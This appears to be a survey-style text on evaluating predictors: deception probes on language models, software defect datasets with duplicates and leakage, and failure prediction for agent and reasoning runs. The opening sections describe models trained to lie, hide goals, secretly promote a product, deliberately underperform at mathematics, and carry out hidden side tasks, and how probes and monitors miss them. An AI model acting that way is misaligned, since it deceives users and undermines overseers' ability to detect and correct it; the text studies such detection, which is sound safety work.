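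Al Zami and colleagues give a reason to doubt what the last column of the table may suggest, that the activations contain a clear signal of lying and the probes only need better training data. For Llama, 125 of the 139 lies in the knowledge reports are denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. A rule that ignores the activations and checks only whether the reply denies knowledge has an AUROC of 0.916. A probe trained on this dataset could therefore score well by learning the wording, much as the classifier on PC2 did no better than a line count.

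To remove this clue, they compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama this left 78 lies and 112 honest replies. Three of their detectors, built from activations recorded while the model played honest and deceptive characters, scored between 0.71 and 0.72, no better than the best random directions in the activations, which reached 0.733. To build a direction based on knowledge, they then took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, inserted the same denials after each, and subtracted one group's average activations from the other's. This direction scored 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral. It barely beat the random directions on Qwen and did not beat them on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. The lies and honest denials still answer different questions, so some of the remaining signal may come from the topic.

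Their results also show that a detector with a good AUROC can perform poorly at a strict threshold. A standard probe on Llama's middle layer ranked the knowledge reports with an AUROC of 0.936 but flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold. When they set a separate threshold for each dataset, with a false-alarm rate of 1% on its own honest answers, none of the six detectors they tested this way caught half of the lies on any of the four models. In the example with 100 deceptive outputs, more than 50 would go unreviewed.

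Some of the labels are also doubtful. Cooney and colleagues used a model without the usual refusal training to check the harm-pressure choice data for Llama. Its output contradicted the supposedly correct answer for 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. If the output was right each time and those "lies" were actually correct answers, a perfect detector would appear to have a recall of only 66%. Smith and colleagues found a different problem in an earlier version of the dataset, where Gemma often picked a wrong answer and then told the user it had done so on purpose.

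Natarajan and colleagues tested the 2025 probe design on ten datasets, including some from LIARS' BENCH, using the small model Gemma 2 9B. The AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 on one part of MASK to 0.984 on the convincing game. They conclude that developers should use separate probes for the types of deception they worry about. Using the best of their specialised probes for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but they selected those probes using the test results. A single probe chosen on separate data reached only 0.721.

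### Models trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues tried to get better labels by training models whose beliefs they could check. They wrote instructions for seven hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or treating the user as a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. They recorded how two Qwen models behaved under these instructions, then trained the models on edited recordings with the instructions removed, which produced 13 usable models. The models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers kept only lies where the reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also looked for the belief's effects elsewhere. For example, one model used the feminine form of the verb when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French.

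The detectors did much worse on these models than on prompted lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest answers left unflagged, so guessing scores 0.5. For the 2025 probe design, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52. A new probe, trained on the model's answer to "did you lie in the last message?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, which doesn't depend on a threshold, so part of the problem is where the threshold was set. The 2025 design also performed at chance when a Qwen model was only instructed to hide the user's gender, so the models' training is not the only cause.

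A language model that read the reasoning scored highest, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. Smith and colleagues had warned that labels like these exclude any deception that a model does not write down. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors fall far short of the strong hope, but that the weak hope remains plausible.

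### The case for deception probes

Even a flawed probe has advantages over a language model that reads transcripts. It takes very little compute to run, and it may work when the written reasoning is missing or misleading. More capable models may also be easier to probe. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors across 31 open models and found that all four performed better on more capable models, though only for prompted lies.

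The strongest results so far come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Telling FIBS* that earlier probes were too simple and had too little training data. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and trained four types of probe, including ones that combine activations from many tokens and six layers. The probes are meant to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false, whatever its intentions. In the training data, the evidence against each false statement is usually in the transcript itself, as when a model gives a wrong answer and then says that it answered accurately. This makes the labels much easier to check. The researchers estimate that 0.74% are wrong, though they measured this against another language model's judgments. However, the probes are not designed to catch a model that misleads with true statements.

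They tested the probes on agents in SHADE-Arena, where an agent does a normal task and, in half the runs, also a hidden side task. After each step, they appended the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". The best probe's AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, the best probe flagged 73% of the steps after the side task began on Qwen3.5-397B, 65% on Kimi K3 and 46% on Nemotron-3 Ultra.

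These figures somewhat overstate the probes' performance, because the researchers set the thresholds on the test data and the best type of probe varied by model. On the other hand, a monitor needs to catch only one step to stop a run. A single false alarm would also stop an honest run, and an honest run of 50 steps would have about a 39% chance of at least one if the alarms were independent. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in realistic deployments.

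The agents carried out the side tasks because their instructions told them to, so these results are still open to the objection about instructed deception. A test on political censorship is less open to it, because Chinese models often give false answers to sensitive questions when the prompt doesn't tell them to lie. On 90 such questions, all four types of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest. This is good evidence that the probes detect some uninstructed falsehoods. However, the test included only answers that another model rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, so the AUROCs don't reflect how the probes perform on borderline cases.

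Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested seven of the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie, plus a new one of their own. Their probes compared true and false denials of a hidden goal, with the reasoning removed. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide the user's gender. So the earlier failures on trained lies were at least partly due to the probes and their training data. They also tried a much simpler method, asking the model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This did equally well, with a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

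On the eighth model, which deliberately does badly at mathematics, the AUROC was only 0.63. The researchers blame the label, because the model may not believe it has this goal when it denies it. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour, which supports their explanation. But a deception probe is hard to test when the model's beliefs are uncertain, because a low score can mean either that the probe missed a lie or that there was no lie to detect.

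Their own model, a clearer case, secretly promotes a fictional cloud provider to business customers and behaves normally with free users. When the model denied this goal to business customers, the probe caught 94% of the lies at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but it flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may "believe" the denial when it talks to free users, in which case the probe is working as intended. Even so, an auditor who tested only the free version would have found almost no sign of the hidden goal.

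## Repeated records, future information and module size in defect data

Defects are rare in the NASA datasets, which also contain many exact copies of rows. The same row can therefore appear in both the training and test data. Gray, Bowes and colleagues (2011), in *The misuse of the NASA metrics data program data sets*, cleaned all 13 datasets and removed between 6% and 90% of the recorded values, where a value is one metric of one module. They concluded that most experiments on these data may have produced wrong findings, mainly because of the copies.

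### Copies in both training and test data

Two modules produce the same row if all their metrics and their labels match. This can easily happen with very small functions, such as those that only return a stored value. Other modules can also match despite having forty metrics, because many NASA metrics are calculated from other metrics and the underlying counts are whole numbers. Even so, Gray (2012), in *Software Defect Prediction Using Static Code Metrics*, finds it hard to believe that more than 60% of the modules in a large system would match another module on every metric and label. Data collection errors probably produced some of the repeated rows, but nobody can check because the code is not public.

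Gray ran ten-fold cross-validation 10,000 times on each dataset, with a different random split each time, and measured the share of test rows that also appeared in the training data. The share averaged 91% for PC5, 84% for MC1 and 82% for PC2.

To find out how much this could matter, Gray generated 1,000 rows of random numbers and labelled half of the rows defective, so there was no real pattern to learn. Gray then added copies of some rows and tested a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The last column of the table gives Gray's results. The two middle columns are calculated by assuming that the classifier is always right about rows it has seen and guesses the rest.

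| Rows copied | Test rows also in training | Accuracy expected from memory alone | Accuracy measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% | 47.8% |
| 25% | 36% | 68% | 67.4% |
| 50% | 60% | 80% | 80.2% |
| 75% | 77% | 89% | 88.4% |
| 100% | 90% | 95% | 95.0% |

For example, when every row has a copy, the copy of a given test row has a 90% chance of being in the training data. A classifier that memorizes the training rows and guesses on the rest then has an expected accuracy of 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%. Gray measured the same figure, so memorization explains practically the whole increase.

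Repeated records probably inflated the 2007 NASA results less than those of studies that used random forests, because the 2007 study used naive Bayes, which is less sensitive to repeats. However, the study kept only two or three metrics per dataset, and records with fewer metrics are more likely to match.

Deleting the copies creates a new problem. Nearly all of them are copies of sound modules, so removing them raises the proportion of defective ones. In PC5, Gray's cleaning reduced the number of modules from 17,186 to 1,699 but the number of defective ones only from 516 to 459, which raised the base rate from 3% to 27%. With the average recall and false-alarm rate of the 2007 study, this change alone would raise precision from 8% to 51%. If the copies represent real modules, a team would have to deal with all of them, and 8% is the relevant precision.

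Shepperd, Song and colleagues (2012), in *Data Quality*, also argue against always deleting copies, because the right choice depends on the study's purpose. They think copies make a predictor look too good if the aim is to estimate how it will perform on other software, but that real modules with identical metrics give it a fair opportunity to learn if it will be used in the same setting. This distinction is reasonable, but a lookup table could exploit the copies too, so success on them is not evidence that a classifier has found a general pattern.

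Shepperd and colleagues also found that researchers had been using two different versions of the NASA data. Both versions of PC2 have 5,589 rows, but one contains 4,621 identical rows and the other 984. Some values were impossible, such as a module with 1.1 lines of code. More than a quarter of the 208 studies in Hall and colleagues' review had used NASA data. Shepperd and colleagues released cleaned versions so that later results would at least be comparable.

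Petrić, Bowes and colleagues then found problems in the cleaned versions of the NASA data sets, which they reported in *The Jinx on the NASA Software Defect Data Sets*. The length of a module should equal the sum of its blank lines, comment lines, code lines and lines with both code and comments. Even when they allowed a discrepancy of one line, 80% of the modules in PC4 broke this rule. Deleting every module that broke it left no defective modules in PC4 or MC1. So many violations may mean that NASA's tool counted lines in an unexpected way, not that the rows are corrupt, but nobody can check this without the source code.

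Cleaning the data can also change a study's conclusions. Petrić and colleagues cite a study that compared more than 20 classifiers on the original data and found no significant difference among the best 17. A similar study on cleaned data found that the choice of classifier did matter.

### Training on later changes

Cross-validation has a further problem when the cases are code changes, which happen in order. A random split can train a classifier on changes from 2014 and then test whether it predicts defects in changes from 2012. Tan (2015), in *Online Defect Prediction for Imbalanced Data*, measured the effect on a Cisco project and six open-source projects. In the time-ordered test, the classifier could use only earlier changes and the labels known at the time.

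| Project | Precision, cross-validation | Precision, time order | Recall, cross-validation | Recall, time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco project | 55.5% | 18.5% | 12.3% | 13.6% |
| Linux | 59.0% | 38.9% | 49.0% | 4.0% |
| PostgreSQL | 65.0% | 57.4% | 58.0% | 30.9% |
| Xorg | 69.0% | 42.4% | 62.0% | 15.6% |
| Eclipse | 59.0% | 45.1% | 48.0% | 17.2% |
| Lucene | 58.0% | 46.2% | 46.0% | 21.7% |
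| Jackrabbit | 72.0% | 59.9% | 72.0% | 41.7% |

Precision fell by an average of 18 percentage points, and recall fell on every project except Cisco's. At Cisco, more than half of the alarms were correct in cross-validation, but fewer than one in five were correct in the realistic test.

Information from the future can leak into the training data in two ways. Suppose a programmer submits the sixth of ten changes, and the fifth contains a bug that the seventh will fix. Cross-validation can put the seventh to tenth changes in the training data, although they don't exist yet. It also labels the fifth change as defective, although nobody knows about the bug yet. Training only on earlier changes removes the first leak but not the second.

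Leakage may not explain the whole drop. On Linux, the training sets in the time-ordered test averaged 1,608 changes, compared with about 9,400 in cross-validation, and that difference alone could have reduced performance. A cleaner comparison would have used training sets of equal size, but the time-ordered figures are still closer to the performance a team would see in practice.

Tan then tried resampling and other classifiers, and reported the settings with the highest precision on each project. Resampling raised precision on Linux to 73.7%, but recall was only 0.9%. Tan seems to have chosen these settings using results from the test changes, which is also a form of leakage because a team would not have those results when choosing settings.

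The same mistake can happen with whole releases. Bangash (2019) calls it "time-travel" and gives the example of three projects with releases between 2008 and 2010, where some pairings of training and test data use a later release to predict defects in an earlier one.

Later labels are a particular concern with vulnerabilities, which are faults that an attacker can exploit. Researchers usually label a file as vulnerable from the day the vulnerability entered the code, even if nobody noticed it until much later. Jimenez, Rwemalika and colleagues (2019) called this the perfect labelling assumption in *The Importance of Accounting for Real-World Labelling When Predicting Software Vulnerabilities*, and also tested predictors trained only on vulnerabilities already discovered. Those predictors had a mean MCC of 0.08 for Linux, 0.22 for OpenSSL and 0.10 for Wireshark, according to Sellitto, Sheykina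 and colleagues in *An Empirical Study on the Performance of Vulnerability Prediction Models*. For comparison, the NASA classifier had an MCC of about 0.11 on PC2.

Sellitto and colleagues ran an experiment to separate the two leaks. They used cross-validation with perfect labels, then trained on earlier releases, first with perfect labels and then with only the labels available at the time. Their predictor used 12 code metrics on two web applications, phpMyAdmin and Moodle, and its performance dropped considerably outside the idealised setting.

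It is less clear which realistic test is best. *Today's cat is tomorrow's dog* (2025) argues that training on a project's whole history gives overly optimistic results, but that earlier corrections can be too conservative. Labels also keep changing after the test as people discover more vulnerabilities, so even a fair test may not show how well a predictor will perform in future.

### Vulnerability detectors on cleaner data

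Newer vulnerability detectors apply deep learning to source code rather than to a table of metrics. Some studies reported recall and F1 of up to 99%. Chakraborty, Arumugam and colleagues (2024) retested four well-known detectors, DeepWukong, LineVul, ReVeal and IVDetect, on Real-Vul, a dataset they built to resemble practical use. The detectors performed worse than the earlier scores suggested, especially when they had to examine entire codebases. Earlier tests had often used only code from the commits that fixed vulnerabilities. In practice, a detector must also examine code that no security fix has touched, and it can raise a false alarm on any function that isn't vulnerable.

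*Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) also found problems with the labels. In real-world datasets, between 20% and 71% of the vulnerability labels were inaccurate, and up to 47% were inconsistent. Many datasets are built from commits that fix a security flaw, and label the functions changed in those commits as vulnerable. But the same commit can also rename a variable or tidy up a neighbouring function, so a detector trained on these labels partly learns to recognise code that programmers tidy up.

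*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) raises a more basic objection. Nine in ten papers from the previous five years gave the detector a single function and asked whether it contained a security flaw. The researchers inspected vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions from the most popular datasets and found that in almost all cases nobody could answer this without seeing more of the program. For example, a function that copies text into a fixed amount of memory is safe only if every caller checks the length first. Many of the functions labelled safe would be vulnerable in a different program.

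A detector that still scores high on such functions must be using something other than the flaw, such as the code's topic or a particular project's style. Better labels would not solve this, because the input lacks the necessary information.

The PrimeVul dataset introduced a stricter test, which pairs a vulnerable function with its fixed version. The two versions have much the same length, topic and style, so a detector can't use these to tell them apart. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) summarises results on several datasets of this kind. On two of them, the scores of the most capable language models tested differed by only four to six percentage points from those of open models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. On a third, every model, from one with 4 billion parameters to GPT-4.1-mini, scored between 49% and 54%. An earlier study traced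 such low scores to models that give the same answer for both versions.

A model that does this is right about exactly one function in each pair, so its accuracy is 50%. Some tests count a pair only if both answers are right, and then the score depends heavily on how often the model raises a flag. Suppose a model flags each function at random with probability q. It gets both answers right if it flags the vulnerable version and not the fixed one, which has this probability:

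share of pairs right = q × (1 − q)

The model scores 25% if it flags half of all functions and 9% if it flags one in ten, although it has no less information in the second case. The 2026 paper therefore compares real models with an imaginary one that flags functions at a fixed rate.

GPT-4.1-mini is far behind the best models of late 2026, so these results don't show what current models can do. If the model sees only the function, the paired test also has the weakness that *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* describes. The test is fairer to a model that can search the whole program.

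### Defects that nobody has found yet

Defect labels can be wrong because people filed a report in the wrong category or because nobody has found the defect. Misfiled reports may do little harm in training. Tantithamthavorn (2017) found that mislabelled issue reports did not affect the precision of defect predictors. Herbold and colleagues similarly found that wrong labels matter mainly in the test data.

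Undiscovered defects are a bigger problem because they are concentrated in recent code. In Tan's example, two of five training changes contain bugs, but developers have found only one of the two when the prediction is made. The classifier therefore trains on data with a 20% defect rate when the true rate is 40%, and one of the changes labeled clean is defective.

Tan's solution was to leave a gap between the training changes and the test changes, so that developers had time to find more of the bugs. On Jackrabbit, a gap of 0.2 years raised precision by an average of 14 percentage points. But the gap removes the newest changes, which are probably the most similar to the ones the team wants to predict.

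Test data must also be old enough for most of their bugs to have been found. Tan left out the last 1.5 years of Lucene's history and the last 6.2 years of Eclipse's because too many of the bugs in those periods would still have been unknown. A team may therefore have to wait years for trustworthy results on its current predictor, and it will probably have replaced that predictor by then.

Undiscovered defects don't always make a predictor look better. In a hypothetical example, a predictor flags 100 modules. Developers know of 50 defective modules, and another 50 have undiscovered defects.

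| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known defects | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Undiscovered defects | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Measured against only the known defects, precision is 40% and recall is 80%. The true figures are both 60%, so the labels make precision look too low and recall too high. Recall looks too high in this example because the predictor is better at finding the kind of defect that people had already found.

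If the labels come from testing, a predictor could easily score well and still miss faults that appear in use. In the commercial system that Fenton and Neil describe, a predictor that perfectly identified the modules with faults found before release would have excellent recall on the testing data but miss most of the faults that users later ran into. More data from the same testers would not reveal the problem.

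Labels can also be less reliable for one type of file than for another. Tan noticed that programmers often edit test code because the program's functions have changed, not because of a bug, so defect labels on test code may be mostly noise. Changes to test code made up 48% of the changes in Lucene. When Tan removed them, F1 on Lucene rose from 24% to 77% with the settings chosen for the highest precision.

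Some of this improvement must have another cause, though. On Linux, recall rose from 0.9% to 55.4% with almost the same precision, but Tan removed only 27 of 10,443 changes, too few to have had such a large effect directly. Tan reported the most precise of several classifiers each time, so the two results probably come from different classifiers or settings.

### Module size as a confounder

Long modules tend to have more defects because they have more code that could contain mistakes. They also tend to have higher values on most other metrics. A metric can therefore appear to predict defects only because it is related to size, which makes size a confounder. The following hypothetical example compares modules that depend on many other modules with modules that depend on few.

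| | Long modules | Short modules | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 modules with many dependencies | 80, of which 24 defective | 20, of which 1 defective | 25% |
| 100 modules with few dependencies | 20, of which 6 defective | 80, of which 4 defective | 10% |

Modules with many dependencies are two and a half times as likely to be defective as modules with few. But 30% of long modules and 5% of short ones are defective whether they have many dependencies or few, so the number of dependencies doesn't help predict defects once the length is known. A manager who told programmers to reduce dependencies without making modules shorter might not prevent any defects.

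Some metrics measure size by definition. Halstead's "volume", which is in the NASA data, is the total number of operators and operands multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of different ones. His estimate of the number of bugs is the volume divided by 3,000. A module with 300 operators and operands, 32 of them different, has a volume of 300 × 5 = 1,500 and an estimate of 0.5 bugs. A module with 600, also with 32 different, has an estimate of 1 bug. A finding that Halstead's estimate predicts defects is therefore mostly a finding that module length predicts them.

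Module size is not leakage, unlike repeated rows and later labels, because a team knows how long a module is before inspecting it. A predictor that relies on length can therefore make valid predictions. But it is wrong to credit the other metrics, or an elaborate classifier, with results that a line count could achieve, as on PC2.

Adjusting for size can also hide a real cause of defects. Handling many dependencies may lead programmers to write longer modules, and the additional code may contain the defects. Dependencies would then cause defects by making modules longer, but an analysis that compares only modules of equal length would miss this effect. This matters for explaining why code fails, but for prediction it is enough to know whether the metric improves on a line count in new data.

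This comparison is most important for complex models. A neural network that reads source code can infer a function's length from the code, so leaving length out of the inputs doesn't remove its influence. Di Cicco's adjustment for prompt length addressed the same problem in a probe.

### How to check for each problem

Repeated records are the easiest problem to detect. Researchers can search the test data for rows that also occur in the training data, and report results for seen and unseen rows separately. Gray suggests storing the training rows in a lookup table and checking it before using the classifier. The score of the table alone is then a useful baseline. If the copies may be real modules, it is better to delete the matching rows from the training data than from the test data, so the test data keeps its true base rate.

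To detect information from the future, researchers need to know when each row's code was written and when its label became known. The training data should include only rows whose code existed at the time of the prediction, with the labels people would have given them then. If the training sets are the same size, the three tests that Sellitto and colleagues used show how much of the apparent performance comes from later code and how much from later labels.

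People have to read the code to find label errors. They should check a random sample that includes unflagged modules with no known defects, because a sample of only flagged modules can't reveal missed defects. The sample has to be large when defects are rare. In PC2, 240 random modules would contain about one defective module. Researchers can also save today's predictions and score them again in a few years, when developers have found more of the defects. They should score user-reported failures separately from faults found in testing.

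To check whether a predictor adds anything beyond module size, researchers can compare its ranking of the test modules with a ranking by line count. If the predictor does better, they can test whether it still separates defective from sound modules of similar length. Paired tests like PrimeVul's are a stricter version of this comparison, because the two functions in each pair differ by little more than the fix.

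## Agent runs: telling a hard task from a failing attempt

Task difficulty can make a predictor of agent failures look more accurate than it is, much as module size does for a defect predictor. An agent fails almost every time on some tasks and almost never on others, so a score that tracks task difficulty will rank most failures above most successes even if it contains no information about how a particular run is going.

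Whether that is a problem depends on the decision. A team choosing which tasks to give an agent wants to know which ones are hard, but a team deciding whether to stop a run needs to know whether this attempt is more likely to fail than another attempt at the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues separated task difficulty from the risk that a particular attempt will fail by studying collections in which the same model attempts the same task several times.

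### Two tasks, ten runs each

Their example uses two programming tasks from Django, a web framework. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving the first nine times and the second once. Suppose a score gives every run its task's failure rate, which is 0.1 for the first task and 0.9 for the second. There are ten failed runs and ten successful ones, so there are 100 ways to pair a failure with a success:

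| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Higher risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second task | First task | 9 × 9 = 81 | Failed run |
| First task | Second task | 1 × 1 = 1 | Successful run |
| First task | First task | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie |
| Second task | Second task | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie |

Ties count as half, so the pooled AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. The within-task AUROC uses only the last two rows, where every pair is a tie, so it is 0.50. The score separates the tasks very well but can't help find the one run that solved the second task.

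### Why pooled AUROC hides the difference

Pooled AUROC can be split into an average over same-task pairs and an average over cross-task pairs. If w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task, then:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

In the Django example, w is 18 / 100 and the cross-task AUROC is 81 / 82, or 0.988. The formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90, as before.

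With more tasks, w shrinks quickly. If task t has F(t) failed runs and S(t) successful ones, then:

w = sum of F(t) × S(t) over all tasks / (all failed runs × all successful runs)

If every task had the same number of runs and the same failure rate, w would be one divided by the number of tasks, or 0.2% for 500 tasks. Real values are lower because a task that the agent always or never solves adds many cross-task pairs but no same-task pairs. In one collection of 500 tasks with ten runs each, w was 0.068%. If a predictor's ranking of same-task pairs in that collection improved from chance to perfect, and its ranking of cross-task pairs stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.0003.

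Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used these collections, most of which consist of programming tasks. Where there are several models, w counts only pairs from the same model:

| Collection | Models | Tasks | Runs | Model–task pairs with both outcomes | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Three Llama 3 models | 3,591 | 80,036 | 22.0% | 0.025% |
| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 6,306 | 67,074 | 27.6% | 0.0034% |
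| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 134 | 6,834 | 21.9% | 0.0088% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Laguna-XS.2 | 500 | 5,000 | 40.6% | 0.068% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 5,000 | 34.8% | at most 0.068% |

### Predictors that never see the run

The researchers built a "difficulty oracle", which scores each run by how often the same model failed in its other runs of the same task. Its pooled AUROC was 0.945 on SWE-agent and 0.974 on SWE-rebench. Published failure predictors often have reported AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94, so a score that uses no information from the run itself can match or beat them.

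The oracle requires earlier outcomes, which a team doesn't have for a new task. A predictor that used only the task text and the code repository's name did much worse than the oracle, with a pooled AUROC of about 0.6. But on LiveClawBench, a predictor that used only the benchmark's difficulty ratings and subject labels reached 0.826. Predictors that used data from the run scored between 0.73 and 0.75 pooled, and between 0.50 and 0.54 within tasks. A team choosing by pooled AUROC would therefore pick the ratings and labels, which can't distinguish two runs of the same task.

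Other researchers' monitors did no better early in a run. The released system from *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts from a partial run whether an agent will succeed. On SWE-rebench, it reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, but its within-task AUROC after one step was between 0.49 and 0.52. By the end of the run, the pooled AUROC had risen to 0.77, while the within-task AUROC was still below 0.58.

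### Activation probes and run length

Activations might contain signs of failure that the text of a run does not. To test this, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on four layers of the two models from Latent Programming Horizons, using the last token the agent had produced at each cut-off. The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna. When they added a feature that revealed the outcome, the same procedure scored 1.000, so a fault in the procedure probably doesn't explain the low scores.

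The researchers could, however, recover the length of the run so far almost perfectly from the activations, and could often tell which repository the agent was working on. They therefore built a baseline from the number of tokens so far, its logarithm and the number of turns. On Laguna, this baseline beat the best activation probe in pooled AUROC at all four cut-offs, by 0.03 to 0.09, but the baseline's within-task AUROC was about 0.50. The PC2 result showed the same pattern, with lines of code in place of run length.

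The experiment can't rule out a weak signal. With only 142 Laguna tasks that had both outcomes and were short enough to use, the results make a within-task AUROC of 0.55 or more unlikely but leave 0.53 possible. A probe that combined several layers or many tokens might find a signal that these simple probes missed.

Run length can also leak into a predictor through the choice of cut-off. Some studies test a monitor after, say, 25% of each run, a point that can't be known until the run has ended. If the monitor is given ten turns at that point, the size of its input reveals that the run lasts about 40 turns, and long runs may fail more often. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt Automata, a monitor by Cho and colleagues, and measured an AUROC of 0.63 at the 25% mark. The AUROC was 0.57 when they instead used a fixed number of turns that showed the monitor about as much of the run. Final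 length alone gave an AUROC of 0.61, so most of the difference probably came from the leak.

### Later in the run, and with weaker models

Same-task prediction improves as a run goes on, at least for some agents. Among SWE-agent runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Both figures come from the same runs, so the increase isn't a result of short runs dropping out. On SWE-rebench, where the model is stronger, the within-task AUROC stayed at about 0.50 through 20 turns.

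Part of the explanation may be that nothing has gone wrong yet. If a run's outcome depends on a choice the agent makes at turn 30, two runs can be equally promising at turn five, and no predictor could tell them apart. In that case, even a well-built probe would have a low AUROC at early turns.

Weaker models' failures also seem easier to predict. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC had a correlation of −0.66 with capability. The AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model, and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. These figures are noisy because there are only 1,000 same-task pairs in total, or about 59 per model. The SWE-agent runs provide better evidence, with 220,055 pairs, and show the same pattern. After ten turns, the AUROC was 0.64 for the smallest Llama model and 0.57 for the largest. The models differ in other ways too, so capability may not be the cause. If it is,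 results from small models will make early failure prediction look easier than it is for the agents people deploy.

### Early probes in mathematical reasoning

The same problem affects studies of models that reason at length before answering. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained probes on the first few tokens of a model's reasoning about mathematics problems. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens, and David concluded that the model's own assessment of its success emerges almost immediately.

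There was one run per problem, so every pair compared two different problems and w was zero. Half of the 1,500 problems were easy and half were hard. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy half and 32.1% of the hard half. A score based only on which half a problem was in would therefore have an AUROC of (0.726 + 0.820) / 2 = 0.77, where 0.726 is the share of successes that were on easy problems and 0.820 is the share of failures that were on hard ones. The probe did much better than David's baselines, which used token probabilities and length, but David did not compare it with a measure of difficulty.

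Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, repeated the experiment on public data with 256 attempts at each of 128 problems. The attempts came from a different model, with 7 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. After four tokens, the reconstructed probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to David's result. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, the same probe had a within-problem AUROC of 0.496 (95% confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527). It was no better than chance at any of ten points up to 512 tokens.

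A measure of problem difficulty alone did better than the probe. When Bulut scored each attempt by the success rate of the other 255 attempts at the same problem, the pooled AUROC was 0.981. The same method reached 0.873 on 192,315 answers from DeepSeek-R1, even though most problems had only one other attempt to go by.

Bulut did find that activations carry some information about whether an individual attempt will fail. A probe trained after subtracting each problem's average activations reached a within-problem AUROC of 0.556 at 32 tokens. Separate probes for each problem worked well on three of the 22, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92 after four tokens. In two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning. The three problems account for only 84 of 2,178 failures. These results suggest that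 an early probe can catch a rare, distinctive kind of failure on a problem the model usually solves, while missing the common failures on hard problems.

One reconstruction with a different model doesn't prove that David's probe learned only difficulty, but the pattern is widespread. In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 attempts per question from four small models on three benchmarks. Comparing only attempts at the same question lowered the average AUROC from 0.68 to 0.55 on one benchmark, from 0.66 to 0.51 on another and from 0.72 to 0.52 on the third. Among the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the one clear exception was a drop from 0.63 to 0.62.

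The usual way of training probes may be part of the problem. A probe trained on a mixture of questions is rewarded mainly for recognising hard ones. He et al. instead trained probes on pairs of successful and failed attempts at the same question, at similar stages of the reasoning, and these probes were better at ranking attempts at the same question. For agents, the gains have been small. Esfandyaridoulabi et al. tried this training on the SWE-agent runs and reached only 0.547 after five turns.

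### Three kinds of wrong answer

A probe that reads the finished reasoning has more information to use. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested such probes on two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*. The probe's AUROC for wrong answers was 0.81 on both models. A classifier that used 11 features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model backtracked, scored 0.78 on the smaller model and 0.77 on the larger one. The probe's advantage was smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as evidence that it used information in the activations.

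They also checked which failures the probe caught. They had the model continue several times from many points in each wrong attempt and counted how often it reached the right answer. They called a point unrecoverable if no more than 10% of continuations succeeded from that point and from each later point they tested. They used these results to sort the failures into three types. The table shows how many of each type the probe missed when it flagged attempts with an estimated chance of being correct below 50%.

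| Type of failure | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecoverable from the start | 72% | 80% |
| Became unrecoverable partway through | 71% | 81% |
| Recoverable to the end | 49% | 47% |

Each type of failure calls for a different response. If the attempt could still have succeeded right up to the end, a new attempt will probably work. If the problem was too hard for the model from the start, a stronger model may be needed. If one step ruined the attempt, the model could go back to the point before that step.

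The probe was best at catching failures on problems that the model could solve. A probe that had learned only to recognise hard problems should have been worst at catching these, so this one must have picked up something else in the reasoning. That fits the evidence that more information about a run is available towards its end. The miss rates apply only to the 50% threshold.

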